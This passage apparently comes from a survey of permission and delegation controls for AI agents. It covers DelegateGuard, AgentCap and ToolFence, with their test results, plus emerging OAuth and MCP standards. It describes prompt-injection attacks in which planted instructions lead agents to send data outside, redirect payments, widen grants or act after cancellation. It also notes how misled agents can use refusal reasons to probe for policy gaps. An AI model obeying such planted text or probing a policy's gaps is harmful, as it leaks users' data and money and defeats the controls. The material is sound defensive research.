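| Data label | Confidential contract | Confidential contract |
| Operations | Read, transform, send, delegate | Transform, send |
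| Destinations | The user, internal systems | The user |
| Delegation depth | 1 | 0 |

The contract contains a planted instruction to send all its restrictive clauses to an outside web address. The formatter proposes to do so. DelegateGuard checks that the formatter holds the grant, that the purpose, operation, data and destination all fall within it, and that nobody has cancelled it or the grant above it. The grant doesn't cover the outside address, so DelegateGuard blocks the message. The formatter can still send the finished summary to the user.

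The orchestrator also could not have given the formatter permission to send to the outside address, because it did not have that permission itself. If the user cancels the task, DelegateGuard cancels both grants, so a formatter that was waiting in a queue can start but cannot send anything.

### What the tests of DelegateGuard found

Tran-Truong and colleagues built 45 attacks on five office workflows, such as sorting email and reviewing code. The attacks tried to send data outside, widen a grant or act after a cancellation. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, attempted what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 cases respectively. DelegateGuard blocked every attempt, which was guaranteed because each one broke a rule it checks.

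In a more informative test with longer conversations, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without protection and in 9 of 45 with DelegateGuard. All 45 harmless runs finished, so the test showed no loss of completed tasks. However, each workflow had only one legitimate destination, which the researchers had put in the grant. Tasks that turn out to need something unexpected would be a harder test.

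All nine leaks occurred in code review, where the agent had to post a comment that outsiders could read, and it included the secret. DelegateGuard does not look at a message's content or length, so it has to treat a harmless comment and one containing the secret the same way. The paper proves that no monitor of this type can prevent such leaks. Anyone who reads the comment can see the leak, unlike the scheduling leak that single-run monitors miss.

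In a test with scripted agents, a filter that searched outgoing messages for the secret stopped every leak but let only 20 percent of harmless tasks finish, because legitimate messages to the user contained the same confidential data. A company would therefore want to apply the filter only to destinations that outsiders can see.

The researchers also compared DelegateGuard with a plain list of allowed destinations. Each defence leaked three times in a set of 26 more inventive attacks. In ten other cases, an agent tried either to act after the user had cancelled the task or to send the wrong data to an allowed destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten, whereas the list permitted them.

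### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a new access token for each tool call that the policy approves. In its banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. To get that token, the agent must already have one for reading the account balance and must give an approved reason, such as paying a bill. The recipient must also appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request.

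AgentCap can forbid an agent from holding certain access tokens together, which addresses the risk that the agent will combine permitted steps to gain a more general capability. One customer service policy covered eight tools and forbade six of the 28 possible pairs. An automated check of the policy, run in advance, confirmed that no remaining pair combined sensitive data with a way to send it outside. The check also showed that the agent could never use the tool for deleting customers, because the rules both required and forbade the same combination.

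Short token lifetimes make such rules harder to write. Suppose an agent reads the customer list, waits for that access token to expire and then asks to send an email. It never holds both tokens at once, but the list is still in its memory, so the rule has to cover every token the agent has held during the task.

When an agent delegates to a helper, AgentCap requires that the helper's budget be no larger than the agent's own. By itself, this rule would let an agent with ten calls give ten calls to each of five helpers, so whoever enforces the limit has to count the helpers' calls toward one shared total.

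Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked versions. Successful attacks on GPT-5.4 fell from 33 percent to zero, and attacks on the older GPT-4o fell from 46 to 5 percent. GPT-5.4 completed seven fewer of the harmless tasks and GPT-4o three fewer. The researchers wrote the policies from the task descriptions, so a company that cannot predict its users' requests might see more tasks fail. They ran each test only once.

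Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o were designed only to produce a misleading written answer, and AgentCap does not check written answers. Others exploited gaps in the policy, such as a sensitive parameter that nobody had marked for protection.

### ToolFence

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) focuses on attacks that use the right tool with the wrong details. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, but an attacker has hidden an instruction elsewhere to pay the same amount to a different account. A list of permitted tools would allow either payment.

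Before the agent reads any outside material, a separate language model writes a policy from the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools. The policy can fix a parameter to a value in the request, require it to come from a specific field in a specific tool's output, or leave it free. In the example, the policy sets the amount at $100, requires the recipient to come from the bill, and allows one payment. Ordinary software then checks each call against the policy. If the agent needs a step that the policy omitted, another isolated model can approve it for that task.

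Li and colleagues measured what each part contributes by removing it. They did this with Llama 3.3 on tests that combined hidden instructions with corrupted memory.

| Version | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 45.4% | 40.1% |
| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% |
| No checks on parameters | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| No approval of missing steps | 4.8% | 35.8% |

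Fixing the parameters prevented many attacks, and the agent completed almost as many tasks. Without a way to approve missing steps, however, it completed fewer tasks than it did with no protection, even though the tests included many attacks. Allowing such approvals raised the attack rate by only 0.3 percentage points.

ToolFence did worse against attacks that developed slowly. On a test in which attackers spread instructions across several records, it reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-max from 76 to 29 percent. By the time the agent asked for an extra permission, the harmful step could look like a necessary part of the task, and the reviewing model sometimes approved too much.

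### When the stated purpose is false

In AgentCap, the language model gives the reason for each call, so a model misled by a hidden instruction can give "pay a bill" as the reason for paying a thief. The check on the recipient stops the theft. The reason prevents the agent from reusing an access token for a different stated reason, and Suresh and Gao do not treat it as evidence of good behaviour.

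DelegateGuard also gains little security from the purpose field alone. Attacks that manipulated the purpose name failed because they did not change the permitted data or destinations. A written purpose is therefore most useful as a guide for setting limits that software can check, such as the recipient of a payment.

ToolFence takes the purpose from the user's request, so it doesn't rely on the agent's account of it. But the request can also be wrong. In one test, the request gave the attacker's account number as the new landlord's. ToolFence allowed the payment because the number came from an approved source. Of 285 unauthorised calls, its narrowest policies let through five, all from this task. Catching the error would require independent evidence, such as a rental contract.

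None of the three designs protects against a user who lies. If an employee asks for "ferry research" but wants the searches for a friend's business, all of them treat the request as legitimate. Their threat models assume that the user is honest and that someone else may have misled the agent, which is nearly the reverse of the situation in the resale market.

### Mistakes in the policy

Enforcing a bad policy correctly can be worse than having no policy, because people may trust it. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside destination to the root grant, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. The monitor worked correctly, but the grant allowed what the attackers wanted. Several other mistakes, such as omitting the permission to send, blocked every harmless task instead.

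In DelegateGuard, trusted software creates the grant from a template and needs confirmation from the user or a company rule before adding an outside destination. The prototype does not work out a policy from free text. People write AgentCap's policies and can use the checking program to find dangerous combinations and conflicting rules, but the program cannot detect when they have trusted the wrong source.

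ToolFence uses a model to write the policy, which suits requests that nobody anticipated. The model never receives outside material, so a planted instruction cannot influence the first version of the policy. Trusted software also replaces the model's description of each tool with a fixed one, so the model cannot classify a payment as a harmless lookup. Neither precaution helps if the model misinterprets the request. "Pay the usual supplier" may refer to two companies, and the policy could specify the wrong one for the whole task.

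Delegation can spread such a mistake. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents in a long chain may pass on small misunderstandings without questioning them. Narrowing a helper's permissions does not correct these misunderstandings, because the narrower grant can still be a valid part of a mistaken one. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person about them, even when the requests break no rule.

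### A holder who works for someone else

A holder can carry out a stranger's requests even if nobody can copy its credential (the proxy argument). DelegateGuard offers some protection if only the agent is working for the stranger, because the contract formatter can send its results only to the user and the stranger receives nothing. If the user is helping the stranger, she can forward the results, and DelegateGuard cannot prevent this.

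AgentCap and ToolFence do not directly prevent this either, though they can slow the work or limit what it produces. An AgentCap access token may work only once, but the conditions for issuing tokens do not limit how many an agent can request in succession. ToolFence limits the number of uses per task, but a user can start another task.

A company could add a limit on each employee's total use across all tasks. Suppose each search costs one cent, the company allows each employee 50 a day, and honest work uses 40. An employee who sells the remaining ten at a 30 percent discount earns 7 cents a day, which is hardly worth the effort. The limit is much less effective against anonymous customers, who can open many accounts.

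### Useful tasks that narrow grants block

All three papers report how many harmless tasks an agent could still complete. The models and tests differed, so the figures do not show which design is best.

| Design and test | Successful attacks, before and after | Change in harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| DelegateGuard, scripted agents | 73% to 20% | None |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo | 33% to 0% | −7.2 points |
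| AgentCap, GPT-4o on AgentDojo | 46% to 5% | −3.1 points |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max on AgentDojo | 21% to 0% | −2.0 points |

Whether a loss of seven points is acceptable depends on how common and how harmful attacks are. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks a day and ten of them contain an attack. At the rates for GPT-5.4, AgentCap would prevent about three successful attacks and cause about 720 harmless tasks to fail. This would be worthwhile only if a successful attack were more than about 200 times as harmful as a failed task. An unauthorised bank transfer could easily do that much harm, but a wrong ferry time probably could not. A company could therefore apply the strictest rules only to tools that move money or private data.

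How a design handles unexpected needs also affects how many harmless tasks agents complete. Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with Progent, an earlier system in which a model writes the policy for each task. With GPT-4o, agents completed 78 percent of harmless tasks under AgentCap and 68 percent under Progent. Progent's policies often allowed only parameter values that the model had specified in advance, so other legitimate values failed. AgentCap accepts any value that a trusted source supports.

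When DelegateGuard and AgentCap refuse a call, they return the reason so that the agent can try another route. This helps an honest agent recover, but a misled one can also use the reason to look for a gap. AgentCap therefore lowers an agent's trust score by 30 percent after each refusal. An agent that starts at 0.8 loses permission to write data after the second refusal and all permissions after the third, even if the agent is honest and the refusals result from a badly written policy.

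### What is in use in late 2026

Companies can already use several of the basic controls through OAuth, the standard behind most access tokens. The IETF, which develops internet standards, lists revocation, DPoP and token exchange as existing parts of OAuth. With token exchange, an agent can use its access token to get a narrower one for a helper, but it has to contact the issuing server each time.

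The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project, which maintains the most widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, adopted a new version on 28 July 2026. The project describes it as the largest revision since the launch and says it brings authorisation closer to existing OAuth practice (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers download MCP's software kits 400 million times a month, and Anthropic is adding support for the new version across its products.

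*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes six improvements to authorisation, none of them a fundamentally new concept. One requires software to keep the credentials from one authorisation server separate from those of another. Another works against narrow grants. When an agent needs more access partway through a task, its software should request the new permission while keeping the ones it requested earlier. An agent that reads email in the morning and has to send one message in the afternoon can therefore end up with permission to do both.

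Standards for narrowing permissions from agent to agent are at an earlier stage. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes access tokens that list the permitted tools and the allowed values of their parameters. Each holder could derive a narrower token for the next agent's key without contacting the issuer, and a service could verify the whole chain by itself. Macaroons can be narrowed in a similar way, but these tokens would also be bound to their holders.

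Neil, a reviewer on the IETF's OAuth mailing list, objected that the wider access tokens in the chain remain valid. He asked what would stop an agent at the end of the chain from sending one back to the agent higher up that holds it. The agent at the end lacks the matching key, so it could not use the token directly. But the agent with the key might accept the request and act on it, becoming a confused deputy again.

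At least two competing drafts pursue the same goal. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes chains of key-bound access tokens, as Niyikiza does. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) emphasises limits on scope, amount and time. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) would instead combine existing mechanisms to hide access tokens from agents and cancel whole chains immediately. Anyone can submit such a draft to the IETF, so publication does not mean that the IETF supports it.

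The proposal by Kasselman and colleagues, which has contributors from OpenAI, AWS and Okta, has gone further. An IETF working group on software identity has adopted it and replaced it with its own draft. The July version calls permanent API keys unsuitable for agents and recommends short-lived credentials tied to a cryptographic key. It doesn't explain how to translate a user's task into permissions, which is the first step in tying permissions to a purpose.

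In February 2026, the American standards agency NIST proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents, with comments due by 2 April (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*). NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page still describes the project as a possibility and asks for feedback on its scope.

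DelegateGuard, AgentCap and ToolFence are still research prototypes, and their papers report tests but no use by a company's customers. A company that wants similar protection today can combine short-lived, key-bound access tokens with its own checks on tool calls. It would have to write its own rules for recipients, destinations and delegation, and services run by other companies might not enforce them.
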